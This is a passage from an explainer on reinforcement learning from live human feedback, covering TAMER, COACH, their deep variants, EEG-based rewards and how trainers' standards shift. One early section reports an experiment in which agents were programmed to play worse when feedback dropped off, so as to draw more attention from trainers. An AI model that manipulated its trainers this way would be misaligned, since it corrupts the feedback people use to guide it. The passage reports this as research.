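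The next experiment tested whether an agent could get more feedback by misbehaving. The agent normally chose the Tetris move that it predicted the trainer would reward most. In one group of 30 people, it chose worse moves whenever the trainer's feedback dropped off. It tracked the feedback with a running average in which each move counted a fifth as much as the next. If a trainer who had responded to every move skipped one, the average fell from 1 to 0.2, and a second skip in a row brought it down to 0.04. The agent chose among five moves, ranging from the highest predicted reward to the lowest, and became more likely to pick a bad one as the average fell.

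In a second group, 30 people trained agents that misbehaved at times set by someone else's feedback. This tested whether it mattered that the misbehaviour was a response to the trainer's own silence. In a third group, 19 people trained an agent that always chose the move it rated highest.

Across everyone the researchers analysed, misbehaviour made no significant difference to how often people gave feedback, and the agents that always tried their best learned to play better. The researchers then considered only trainers whose agents had learned to clear more than ten lines per game, arguing that misbehaviour is hard to notice in an agent that plays badly anyway. In this group, trainers whose agents reacted to their silence gave the most feedback. However, the comparison with trainers of well-behaved agents involved groups of only 10 and 16 people, and reached only p < 0.1, short of the usual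 standard for statistical significance. The researchers also chose this subset using the trainers' results, so the finding is tentative and needs testing in another experiment.

Even if the effect is real, the extra feedback did not help the agents. Knox and colleagues suggest that it mostly taught them to distinguish mediocre moves from terrible ones, but they needed to learn which good move was best. The trainers may also have become frustrated and given worse feedback.

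An agent can influence its trainer without playing badly. In another version of the kitchen game, Sophie looked at the objects it might use before choosing one, and looked for longer when it was less certain. MacQuarrie reports that, compared with players whose Sophie didn't do this, these players gave more guidance when Sophie was uncertain and less when it wasn't. In 2013, Li and colleagues extended TAMER to show trainers either how confident the agent was in its actions or a summary of its past performance. According to Knox and Stone, showing this information changed both how much reward people gave and how well the agents learned.

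An agent's behaviour can therefore earn approval and also affect how much approval people give. In all of these cases the researchers programmed the behaviour, and the agent did not discover that looking lost or playing badly could get a response. But a child who acts up when a parent stops paying attention is doing something similar, and Knox and colleagues had that comparison in mind when they designed their experiment.

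### Faces and brain signals

Much of the approval people give one another is unintentional. Zoe may smile at Ana's report without meaning to train her. Some researchers have tried to let machines use such reactions, which they call implicit feedback. A robot could take its trainer's smile or frown as feedback, for example, so the trainer would not have to press a key.

In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who works on human-robot interaction, says that learning from implicit feedback alone was "just so hard". She now combines it with explicit feedback from a button for "good job" or "bad job". One difficulty with facial expressions is that they have many causes. A person might smile because a robot has done well, because it has done something ridiculous, or because somebody else in the room said something.

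Brain signals are another source of feedback. When someone sees a mistake, their brain produces a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential, which electroencephalography (EEG) can detect through electrodes on the scalp. The response is involuntary, so in principle it should contain none of the guidance and encouragement that trainers mix into their keypresses.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this response to train a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a red can and put it down at a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. A classifier estimated the probability that a stretch of EEG contained an error response, and the program turned this into a reward:

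reward = 1 − probability of an error response

A stretch to which the classifier gave an 80% chance of containing an error response was therefore worth 0.2, and one with a 10% chance was worth 0.9. The program combined this number with rewards for completing the task and penalties for collisions. For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained one arm on these rewards and penalties alone, and another with added hand-written rewards for staying close to an ideal path.

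In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the EEG reward, 54% with the hand-written rewards, and none with only the task rewards. Kim and colleagues call the first two results comparable, which is generous given a gap of 15 percentage points, though success rates varied widely between runs. The classifier's accuracy was usually between 70% and 90%, and the arm could learn even from the recordings where accuracy was lower. In a further test, giving the EEG reward more weight sped up learning and improved final performance.

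Nobody watched this simulated arm as it learned. The EEG came from an earlier study in which 12 people watched a different robot do things they did not expect. Kim and colleagues replayed the recordings to the program as if they were arriving live, so the signals were useful only because of how the researchers matched them to the arm's movements. The experiment shows that an arm could learn from a signal this noisy, but not that people watching the arm would produce the right signal at the right moments, or that their reactions would stay the same as it improved.

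The 12 people had never seen the arm or the objects on its table, so they had no chance to express a preference about how close it should go. This also weakens Kim and colleagues' claim that the EEG reward taught the arm to respect people's unspoken preferences, such as keeping well clear of nearby objects. They use that claim to explain why this arm took less direct paths than the one with hand-written rewards.

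Even with a person watching live, an error response would be a narrow kind of approval, because the highest reward it can give means only that nothing looked wrong. A trainer with two keys can at least distinguish a good move from one that was merely not a mistake.

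## TAMER: predicting the trainer's approval

People reward an agent to guide and encourage it as well as to judge what it has done. TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", treats every keypress by the trainer as a judgement of something the agent has just done. It learns to predict these judgements and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone (2008) described a version for slow games such as Tetris in *TAMER*, and extended it to faster tasks a year later.

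At every time step, the program checks whether the trainer has pressed a key. If so, it works out which recent actions the press was probably about, and adjusts its reward model so that the predictions for those actions move towards the reward the trainer gave. Whether or not there was a press, it then predicts the reward for each action available in the current state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

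### Assigning a late keypress to an action

In Tetris it is fairly easy to tell which action a button press was about, because the agent places less than one piece per second and the trainer has time to judge each placement separately. The only complication is that the agent has already chosen its next placement by the time the trainer responds, so it can repeat a mistake once before the first punishment takes effect.

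Mountain car is harder because the car takes a new action about every 0.15 seconds, faster than a person can react. TAMER therefore spreads each press over several recent actions, using a probability distribution over the trainer's delay. If an action began b seconds before the press and ended a seconds before it, its share of the credit is

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = a to x = b

Here f(x) is the probability density for a delay of x seconds, so the credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to that action. The credits for all recent actions add up to 1. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody can respond in less than 0.2 seconds. For mountain car, they treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely, so f(x) is 2.5 in that range and 0 outside it.

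Suppose the trainer presses the reward key just as an action ends. The last four actions then receive these shares:

| When the action took place | Time within the 0.2–0.6 second range | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the press | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds before | 0.10 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |

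The program then compares the press, which counts as +1, with what the model predicted. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that the model stores a separate prediction for each of these actions and that all the predictions are still 0. Their average, weighted by credit, is also 0, so the error is 1. Each prediction changes by

change = step size × error × credit

With a step size of 0.2, the four predictions rise by 0, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075. If the car later repeats the same four actions and the trainer presses the key at the same point, the weighted average of the predictions is about 0.07. The error is 0.93, so the predictions rise by slightly less than before.

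Knox and Stone assume that each press is about a single action, so most of the credit in this example goes to actions the trainer didn't mean. This should do limited harm over a whole session, because the stray credit falls on different actions at different times, while the intended action keeps receiving credit. But TAMER credits a press only to earlier actions, even when the trainer pressed the key to ask for a future one, as Sophie's players often did.

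### Learning to predict approval

A Tetris board of 10 by 20 cells has an enormous number of possible arrangements, and a trainer will see only a tiny fraction of them. The model therefore has to apply what it learns from one board to others. Knox and Stone described each board by 22 features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes, which are empty cells with a block somewhere above them. They described a placement by how it changes these features, and the model predicts the trainer's reward as a weighted sum of the changes:

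R̂(s, a) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w₂₂Δ₂₂

R̂(s, a) is the predicted human reward for taking action a in state s. Each Δ is the change in one feature, and each w is a weight that the program learns. If a trainer punishes a few placements that leave holes, the weight for holes becomes negative. The model then predicts less reward for any placement that adds a hole, wherever the hole is on the board.

The program updates the weights only when the trainer presses a key. It does not treat silence as a reward of 0, because the trainer may be distracted or may have stopped because the agent is already good enough. If silence counted as 0, a well-trained agent's predictions would drift towards 0 after the trainer left, and the agent would gradually lose what it had learned.

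Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, although they had not tested this. So they chose a learning method that keeps adjusting to new feedback. The model's predictions don't have to match the trainer's rewards exactly, and after a short session they usually won't. The agent will still choose as the trainer would want if the model ranks the actions in the same order as the trainer does.

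### Choosing the action with the highest prediction

TAMER's rule for choosing an action is

action = argmax R̂(s, a)

where "argmax" means the action with the highest value. If the model predicts 0.6 for laying a piece flat, 0.1 for standing it upright and −0.4 for covering a gap, the agent lays it flat. It gives no weight to the rewards that later placements might bring. This is the same as reinforcement learning with γ set to 0.

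Setting γ to 0 removes one of the hardest parts of reinforcement learning. An agent that learns Tetris from the score has to work out which of its earlier placements made it possible to clear a line. TAMER assumes that the trainer has already taken the consequences into account, so it treats each press as a label marking a recent action as good or bad. The program only has to learn to predict these labels, as a spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam. This is supervised learning, which is usually faster and more stable than learning from delayed rewards.

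Most reinforcement learning agents need to try actions at random sometimes, in case one turns out to be better than expected. Knox and Stone found that TAMER could usually do without this, because the trainer can make the agent try something else. If the trainer keeps punishing the action the agent chooses, that action's predicted reward eventually falls below another's, and the agent switches. This works less well when the trainer doesn't know that a better action exists, because the agent keeps repeating a mediocre action that earns praise.

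The drawback, as with any myopic agent, is that the trainer has to specify the behaviour step by step. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal give the example of an agent that must learn to go left at a certain corner. Its trainer has to reward the left turn itself. Kermitbot's program, VI-TAMER, keeps the reward model but can also take predicted future rewards into account.

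A TAMER agent uses its stored predictions to choose every action, so it can keep acting when the trainer is silent or has left. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, and their agents kept playing with the policies they had learned. These predictions resemble imagined approval in Byrnes's account, which can guide what people do when nobody is watching. But in his account the thought of being admired is itself rewarding, whereas TAMER's predictions only rank the available actions, and the agent learns nothing further from them until someone presses a key.

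### Tetris, mountain car and a robot

Nine people trained the Tetris agents. Five knew a good deal about artificial intelligence and four had no background in computer science. Each trainer had two practice runs before the one that counted. By the third game of that run, the agents were clearing an average of about 66 lines per game, and they did not improve much afterwards. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that had learned Tetris without a trainer:

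| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned much faster than the other methods, but the best of them eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. TAMER led early partly because its trainers could recognise a good placement from the start. Its early lead was also less unusual than the table suggests, because one version of the relational program cleared about 42 lines in its third game. The program's developers rejected that version because it had lost the skill by the fifth game.

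TAMER's low peak is harder to explain. Some of the most successful programs used the same kind of model and features, so the features were good enough to describe a far better player. Knox and Stone suspected that the cause was adjusting the weights a little after each press, since other programs that learned Tetris in small steps also did badly. They also suggested that a weighted sum of features might represent a good policy but not a trainer's reward. The trainers may also have taught the agents all they could. Most trainers stopped because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better.

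On mountain car, agents trained by 19 people did about as well as a strong conventional reinforcement learning algorithm, and learned faster at first. Each person trained three agents for twenty episodes each, and Knox and Stone treated the first agent as practice. The conventional algorithm, Sarsa(λ), received −1 for every time step the car took to reach the hilltop. Knox and Stone tuned one version of it to do as well as possible over three episodes and another over twenty.

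On average, the TAMER agents consistently beat the version tuned for three episodes. They also beat the version tuned for twenty during the first five episodes, after which the two performed about equally well. Agents trained by the best five people beat both versions throughout, while those trained by the worst five ended up somewhat behind the version tuned for twenty episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

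The comparison favoured Sarsa, because the researchers had tuned its settings over at least fifty rounds, and none of that practice counted towards its twenty episodes. Still, the results on the two tasks suggest that a trainer helps most at the beginning and that programs learning from the score can later overtake those learning from a trainer. Knox's 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, found two ways of combining the trainer's feedback with the score that consistently did better than either alone.

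In simulations such as Tetris and mountain car, the trainer and the program have much the same information about what is happening. A physical robot can perceive events differently from its trainer. In 2013, Knox and colleagues used TAMER on Nexi, a wheeled robot that could turn left or right, move forward or stay still. It chose between these actions based on the distance and direction of an object that the trainer moved around the room. Knox trained it himself, pressing one button on a presentation remote for +1 and another for −1.

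Most of the failed sessions went wrong because the object moved out of range of the cameras. The robot continued to act on the object's last known position while Knox judged it by the real one, so his feedback taught it the wrong thing. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object. They also made each action last at least 1.5 seconds, because the robot took a moment to start moving and feedback could otherwise be credited to the wrong action.

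With these changes, Knox taught the robot four behaviours in four consecutive sessions, each with less than ten minutes of active training. In one, the robot stopped at a conversational distance from the object. In another, it turned from side to side until the object was in front of it. The program was the same each time, and only Knox's feedback and the way he moved the object differed. This shows that a trainer can use TAMER to teach a robot different behaviours, but Knox invented TAMER, and other trainers might not do as well.

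### Deep TAMER

TAMER's early successes depended on features that a programmer had chosen, such as the number of holes on a Tetris board. Deep TAMER, a 2017 extension, instead learns from the images on the screen, using a deep neural network as its reward model. In its test game, Atari bowling, each state is two successive screens of 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers. A few minutes of keypresses provide far too little data to train a large network on such images from scratch.

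The researchers dealt with this partly by training the image-processing part of the network before anyone gave feedback. They recorded screens while the agent played the game at random, and trained one network to compress each screen into a short summary and another to reconstruct the screen from it. They then kept the compressing network fixed, so they needed the trainer's feedback only to train a much smaller network, which took the summary as input and predicted the reward for each of the game's four actions.

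Deep TAMER also reuses feedback, whereas the original program discarded each key press after using it once. Deep TAMER stores every press with the actions it might have referred to, weighted by the same kind of delay distribution. It updates the model as soon as a new press arrives, so that the trainer sees an effect, and again every ten time steps using stored presses. Trainers pressed a key about once every 25 time steps, so most updates came from old feedback.

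In the bowling game, the player positions the bowler, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way down the lane. Nine people each played two games, practised training an agent for ten minutes, and then trained a new one for 15 minutes, typically giving around 1,000 signals. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine people trained an agent that bowled better than they did.

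Five people also trained agents with the original TAMER, but those agents learned nothing useful in the same time. Two leading reinforcement learning algorithms of the day, which had only the game score to learn from, did no better in that time and had not mastered the game even after the 50 to 100 million time steps they normally need.

Bowling suits this kind of training well because a trainer can easily see whether a ball is heading for the pins, even if they could not time the throw themselves. An algorithm that learns from the score has to wait until the ball gets there. Beating the trainers is not very impressive, since they had played only two games, but beating the professional tester is. The experiment shows that people can train an agent to outperform them, as long as they can recognise a good performance.

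### Where the method stands

Deep TAMER's success in bowling carried over only partly to harder games. Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024), in *CREW*, had 50 people train agents for five minutes on a bowling game and ten minutes each on two others. In one, the agent searched a maze for treasure, and in the other it had to catch a fleeing opponent. These two games allow a continuous range of actions, so the agent can't compare the predicted approval for every action. The researchers therefore added a second network that learned to produce the action with the highest predicted approval.

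In bowling, agents trained by the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests beat conventional algorithms by an average of ten points after the same training time. In the treasure hunt they learned faster than the algorithms, but in the chase they did no better. The pattern was similar across all 50 trainers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the method has trouble with more complex tasks.

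People with faster reflexes trained better agents in the chase game. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these trainers' feedback was more likely to be credited to the right action. That would make sense in a fast game, since the program uses the same delay window for everyone. This is only a correlation, and the researchers do not generalize from it.

Deep TAMER also performs poorly when feedback is mistaken. In *CANDERE-COACH* (2024), its performance fell sharply when 30% of the feedback was wrong, while a version with an error-detecting filter still learned the task. When 40% was wrong, the filtered version did much worse but still outperformed the original. The filter needed a small set of feedback known to be correct. The researchers had not yet tested it with human trainers, whose mistakes may follow a pattern that is harder to detect.

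By 2026, researchers mainly used TAMER as a basis for other methods and as a baseline for comparison. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as one of the first methods to resemble those now used to train chatbots, because it learns a reward model from people's judgements and uses that model to shape behaviour. In robotics, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) starts from TAMER to study how a robot's appearance relates to the positivity bias.

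Bahrpeyma's (2026) review of reward methods, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes methods that add a signal to the task's own reward from those that replace it. TAMER and Deep TAMER replace it, because their agents learn from human reward alone. Adding a signal can be safer, because certain fixed additions provably cannot change which policy is best. If such an addition is poorly chosen, it may slow the agent down but won't change its goal. A TAMER agent has no such guarantee, because it relies only on its model of the trainer.

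Several newer systems keep the task's reward and add human feedback to it. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) adds live human reward, and *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) develops this approach by turning the feedback into comparisons. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) adds feedback drawn from recordings of blood flow in the brain. In these systems the agent depends less on its trainer, but someone must already have written the task's goal as a reward. TAMER can teach a behaviour that exists only as a preference in the trainer's mind, such as how far away a robot should stop.

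## COACH: approval as a judgement of improvement

TAMER's reward model makes one prediction for each action in each state, so it can't represent a trainer who praises a move by a clumsy agent and ignores the same move by a skilled one. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people give feedback this way. They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on any green cells.

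Wang (2020), one of the researchers, describes the layout in his thesis, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*. The grid was two cells high and five wide. The dog started in the bottom row, one cell from the left, and the goal was the bottom right corner. The green cells between them stood for grass. A "bad" dog walked straight across the grass. A "good" dog went up, along the top row and down to the goal, which took five moves. An "alright" dog also avoided the grass but first stepped left, so it took seven moves.

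The researchers told participants whether their dog was bad, alright or good to begin with, and showed them examples of each. Participants then watched three trips and judged every move on a slider. It ran from −50 to 50, with labels that included scolding, a mild electric shock, praise and treats, and "do nothing" at 0. The dog ignored all of this, because the researchers had scripted its behaviour. On the first two trips, one group saw a bad dog, another an alright dog and another a good dog. On the last trip every dog was alright, so everyone judged the same opening step to the left:

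| The dog's first two trips | Mean rating of the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (the dog is improving) | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright (it is staying the same) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (it is getting worse) | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been walking on the grass, and to punish it otherwise. The ratings for the improving dog differed significantly from those for each of the other dogs, whose ratings did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

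They call feedback of this kind policy-dependent, because it varies with how well the learner has been behaving. The three groups had the same instructions but had seen the dog behave differently beforehand. A method that assumes feedback depends only on the action would wrongly treat their different feedback as disagreement about stepping left. However, participants had also heard a description of their dog, so the word "bad" may have lowered some people's standards before the dog moved.

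### Advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its current policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in that state and then follows the policy. The advantage is therefore how much more return the agent can expect from taking a than from letting its policy choose the action.

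Suppose that, for the dog's first move, Q is 2 for going right across the grass, 6 for going left and 8 for going up. To keep things simple, suppose also that these values don't depend on the dog's habits. The advantage of each move still does:

| First move | Q | Advantage if the dog always goes right | Advantage if it always goes left | Advantage if it always goes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
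| Left | 6 | +4 | 0 | −2 |
| Up | 8 | +6 | +2 | 0 |

A beginner who always crosses the grass gets 6 points of praise for going up, while an expert gets nothing. Going left brings the beginner praise and the expert blame, although the task and the trainer's wishes are the same. Wang compares this to how a student who usually gets a C is happy with a B, while a student with an A+ average is disappointed with one.

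The dog experiment fits this account only partly. According to the row for going left, people should have been neutral about the dog that stayed the same and harshest on the one that got worse, but they gave the unchanging dog a clearly negative rating. They may have been judging it against the best route as well as against its own past, or they may have lost patience with a dog that had already made the same detour twice and ignored them. The experiment is good evidence that feedback doesn't depend only on the action, but weaker evidence that people's feedback is advantage.

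Advantage would be convenient for people to give, and animal trainers learn to give feedback much like it. It shrinks as the agent improves. If the dog goes up half the time and right half the time, V is 5 and going up has an advantage of 3, which falls to 0 once the dog always goes up. Trainers can therefore taper off their praise without a separate testing phase. Advantage also rewards improvement at every stage, so an agent far from the right behaviour still learns how to get closer, and larger improvements get larger feedback. Silence, which is a rating of 0, means that the action was about as good as usual, so the program should not change the policy.

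### How feedback changes the policy

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is an algorithm that treats feedback as advantage. An actor-critic program has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that judges them, and in COACH the trainer is the critic.

The actor is a policy that gives each action a probability π(a|s), which depends on a set of adjustable parameters θ. A standard result in reinforcement learning gives the gradient of the expected return, the direction in which to change θ to raise the return fastest:

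gradient = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits counting for less, and ∇π(a|s) is the change in θ that makes action a more likely. The program can't compute this sum over all states and actions, but it can estimate it from what the agent actually does, in three steps:

1. The agent takes likely actions more often, so the program divides by π(a|s) to stop them from counting too much. ∇π(a|s) divided by π(a|s) is the same as ∇ log π(a|s).
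2. It subtracts V(s) from Q(s, a), which gives the advantage. This doesn't change the average, because the probabilities add up to 1 and one can rise only if others fall by the same amount.
3. It replaces the advantage, which most programs have to estimate, with the trainer's feedback f.

The update after each action is then

change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

where α is the step size. Suppose the dog's program stores one number for each of its three first moves, and makes each move's probability proportional to *e* raised to that number. All three numbers are 0, so each move has a probability of one third. The dog goes up, and the trainer gives +1. With α at 0.3, the number for going up rises by 0.3 × (1 − 1/3), or 0.2, and the other two fall by 0.1. The dog now goes up about 40% of the time. If it had already been going up 95% of the time, the same reward would have raised the number by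 only 0.015.

COACH has no reward model. It uses the trainer's feedback to change the policy and doesn't need that feedback again. It doesn't predict what the trainer would think of an action, so it has no counterpart to the imagined approval in Byrnes's account.

People respond late, so COACH applies their feedback to the action the agent took d steps earlier. It also gives some credit to the actions before that one, using a running total called an eligibility trace:

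trace = λ × old trace + ∇ log π(a|s) for the action d steps ago

change in θ = α × f × trace

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly credit fades. With λ at 0.9, an action ten steps before the one being judged gets about a third as much credit. Crediting earlier actions helps when feedback is rare, but Wang found in a pilot study that some trainers gave feedback so often that it could destabilise learning. He suggests giving trainers two channels, one with λ near 0 for frequent comments and one with a high λ for judging longer stretches of behaviour.

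### What the convergence result promises

The "convergent" in COACH's name refers to the mathematical result that the policy will settle at a local optimum if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average. No small change would improve such a policy, though a very different policy might be much better.

The feedback can be the advantage or, more generally, Q(s, a) minus any amount that does not depend on the action. This matters because of the positivity bias. An agent's advantages average out to 0 over the actions it takes, since V is the average of Q, so feedback that contains more praise than blame can't be just the advantage. But if the extra praise is the same for every action in a given state, it does not change the average direction of learning, at least when no eligibility trace carries it back to earlier actions. Extra praise for particular actions would still mislead the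 agent.

The result also assumes that the trainer knows how well the agent would do on average. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to know this, and in practice must estimate it by watching the agent. People may not be good at this. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have paid little attention to how users can tell whether their feedback has improved a policy.

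In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can settle on a poor policy if the trainer, instead of judging improvement, passes on the task's own rewards or simply marks each action right or wrong. This happens because COACH ignores the discount factor γ. In their example, one route brings a reward of 4 and then 10, while another brings 10 immediately. An agent with γ below 0.6 should take the immediate 10, but COACH learns to take the other route, as if γ were 1. Shah and colleagues proposed a version called E-COACH that includes γ, and proved that it converges with all three kinds of feedback. However, it may converge to a local optimum or to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but better policies lie close by.

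### Tests with simulated feedback and a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, the method that Sophie's program used, in a larger version of the dog's grid. A program played the trainer and gave one of three kinds of feedback. They ran each combination 99 times:

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 on forbidden cells | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
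| Action feedback: as above, but also +1 for each correct move | Did badly, because it avoided reaching the goal | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Exact advantage | Mostly poor, and still failing after 100 episodes in 14% of runs | Very poor at first, and never improved in 29% of runs | Learned best |

COACH was the only one of the three algorithms that coped with every kind of feedback. But its clearest advantage came with feedback that the researchers had calculated from the agent's policy, more precisely than any person could. They had also simplified TAMER so that it added each reward to its running estimate. The original moves its prediction towards the reward, so it should be better at following feedback that changes over time.

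They then used COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trainer, who was one of the researchers, used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of +1, −1 or +4. The program set λ to 0.95 for +1 and −1, so an action one second earlier got about 21% of the full credit. For +4 it set λ to 0.9999, so an action a minute earlier got about 83%.

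The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes:

- following a pink ball
- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- "hiding" from the ball, by backing away when it was near and turning away when it was far
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- going to the cylinder

For the last of these, the trainer borrowed a technique from animal training. After teaching the robot to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, then gave +4 to reinforce the whole approach. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

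TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two. It kept forgetting earlier lessons. To show how this could happen, the researchers used many rapid rewards to teach a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

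A reward model can produce this odd result if it has learned to predict a large reward. Suppose it predicts 5 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. A single reward of 1 for staying still pulls that prediction down towards 1, and when it falls below 3 the robot moves forward. In COACH, a positive reward for staying still always makes staying still more likely. People who praise less as an agent improves will often give a TAMER agent less reward than it predicts, so this could be a common problem.

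The trainer in the robot test had helped design COACH and knew what kind of feedback would suit it, so the test does not show that other people could train the robot too. Wang later tried COACH and TAMER in simulation on five more complicated tasks, each with several parts, and neither method could learn them.

### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot program relied on hand-made features that detected the colours of the ball and the cylinder. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, replaced these features with a neural network that chooses actions from the raw screen image. They trained the image-processing part of the network beforehand, as in Deep TAMER.

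Deep COACH also stores feedback and reuses it. Each stored item is a stretch of up to ten steps that ends with a reward or punishment. The policy has usually changed by the time an item is reused, so the program weights each action by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one.

An extra term in the update keeps the action probabilities fairly even. Without it, an agent can become almost certain of an action, and then feedback has little effect, as with the dog that went up 95% of the time. Arumugam and colleagues saw the original COACH get stuck like this, repeating one action however much feedback they gave. Deep COACH always takes the most likely action. In theory it should choose at random according to the probabilities, but trainers found random behaviour too hard to judge.

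Two of the researchers trained agents in the video game Minecraft, which they slowed down to give themselves time to react. In one task, the agent had to find a gold block in the middle of a room. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER learned to reach it consistently after a few episodes, while the original COACH sometimes never reached it. In the other task, the agent had to walk clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned to patrol steadily, apart from occasional lapses, but Deep TAMER often stopped along the way, and in some trials forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 rewards and punishments.

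The trainers' feedback tapered off as the agents improved, as expected if feedback reflects advantage. Most of the feedback in the first task was negative, unlike the feedback in the TAMER studies. But these trainers knew the theory, ran only three to five trials per task, and may have given the kind of feedback they expected to work. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with ordinary users for later work.

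### Do people give advantage?

The dog experiment could also be explained by a contrast effect, in which people's judgements of almost anything shift away from what they have just seen. An ordinary gymnast looks worse after a brilliant one, even though nobody is judging improvement. Trainers who had just watched a dog trample the grass might have approved of the next trip more for the same reason.

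Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, looked for contrast effects in feedback to game-playing agents. In six experiments with 900 people in total, participants watched two recordings of an agent playing an Atari game (Pong, Breakout or Beam Rider) and rated each from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). The first recording showed a beginner, an expert or a mediocre player, and the second always showed a mediocre player. After the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, each group had 31 to 41 people.

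In all three games, people rated the mediocre player higher after watching a beginner and lower after watching an expert. In Pong, the effect of watching an expert was weaker and no longer statistically significant when the score was visible. There was also no clear effect when the second player was nearly as good as the expert, perhaps because people couldn't tell the two apart.

So trainers do judge a performance against what came before, but their comparison differs somewhat from advantage, which compares an action with the agent's average from the same state. Participants in this study rated whole games by comparing them with a single earlier game. A trainer who did this would rate a normal performance harshly after one lucky success, even though the agent's policy had not changed.

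On average, changes in the trainer's harshness would do little harm to COACH without a trace. Harshness depends on earlier events, so it shifts the next rating by the same amount whichever action the agent takes. But if a good performance made the trainer harsher, a trace would apply the lower ratings that followed to the actions that produced that performance.

Ramesh and colleagues also simulated trainers whose standards rise as an agent improves, and reported that this cut the agents' performance by up to 98%. They multiplied the game's own rewards by a factor that shrank as the agent's best score rose. In some runs the factor changed once, halfway through training. In others it changed with every new high score. It fell either steadily (a linear change) or steeply (an exponential one). These are the agents' average scores at the end of training:

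| Game | Normal rewards | One change, linear | One change, exponential | Every high score, linear | Every high score, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 | −20.3 | −6.8 |
| Breakout | 24.2 | 40.9 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Space Invaders | 83.1 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 3.4 | 43.8 |
| Beam Rider | 489.4 | 988.5 | 121.9 | 527.5 | 239.7 |

The 98% figure comes from Breakout with an exponential change. With a single linear change, agents did better than normal in all four games, so the damage depends heavily on how sharply standards rise. No human gave feedback in these runs. The agents used a conventional algorithm that adds up rewards over time and has its own critic. The simulation also scaled the rewards down, whereas the experiment found that people's ratings shifted up or down. The simulation shows that shifting standards can ruin an agent that treats approval as a reward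 to maximise, but it doesn't measure how much they would harm COACH.

Later studies also suggest that people's standards change. *Pref-GUIDE* suggests that trainers may reward an agent for trying at first and expect results later. Its analysis grouped similar stretches of behaviour from live training sessions and found that, in longer tasks, trainers scored them differently at different times. This is a problem for methods such as GUIDE, described by Zhang and colleagues, in which trainers give continuous ratings by hovering a mouse over a scale and a model learns to predict those ratings. Rising standards could explain the inconsistent scores, but so could careless or distracted trainers.

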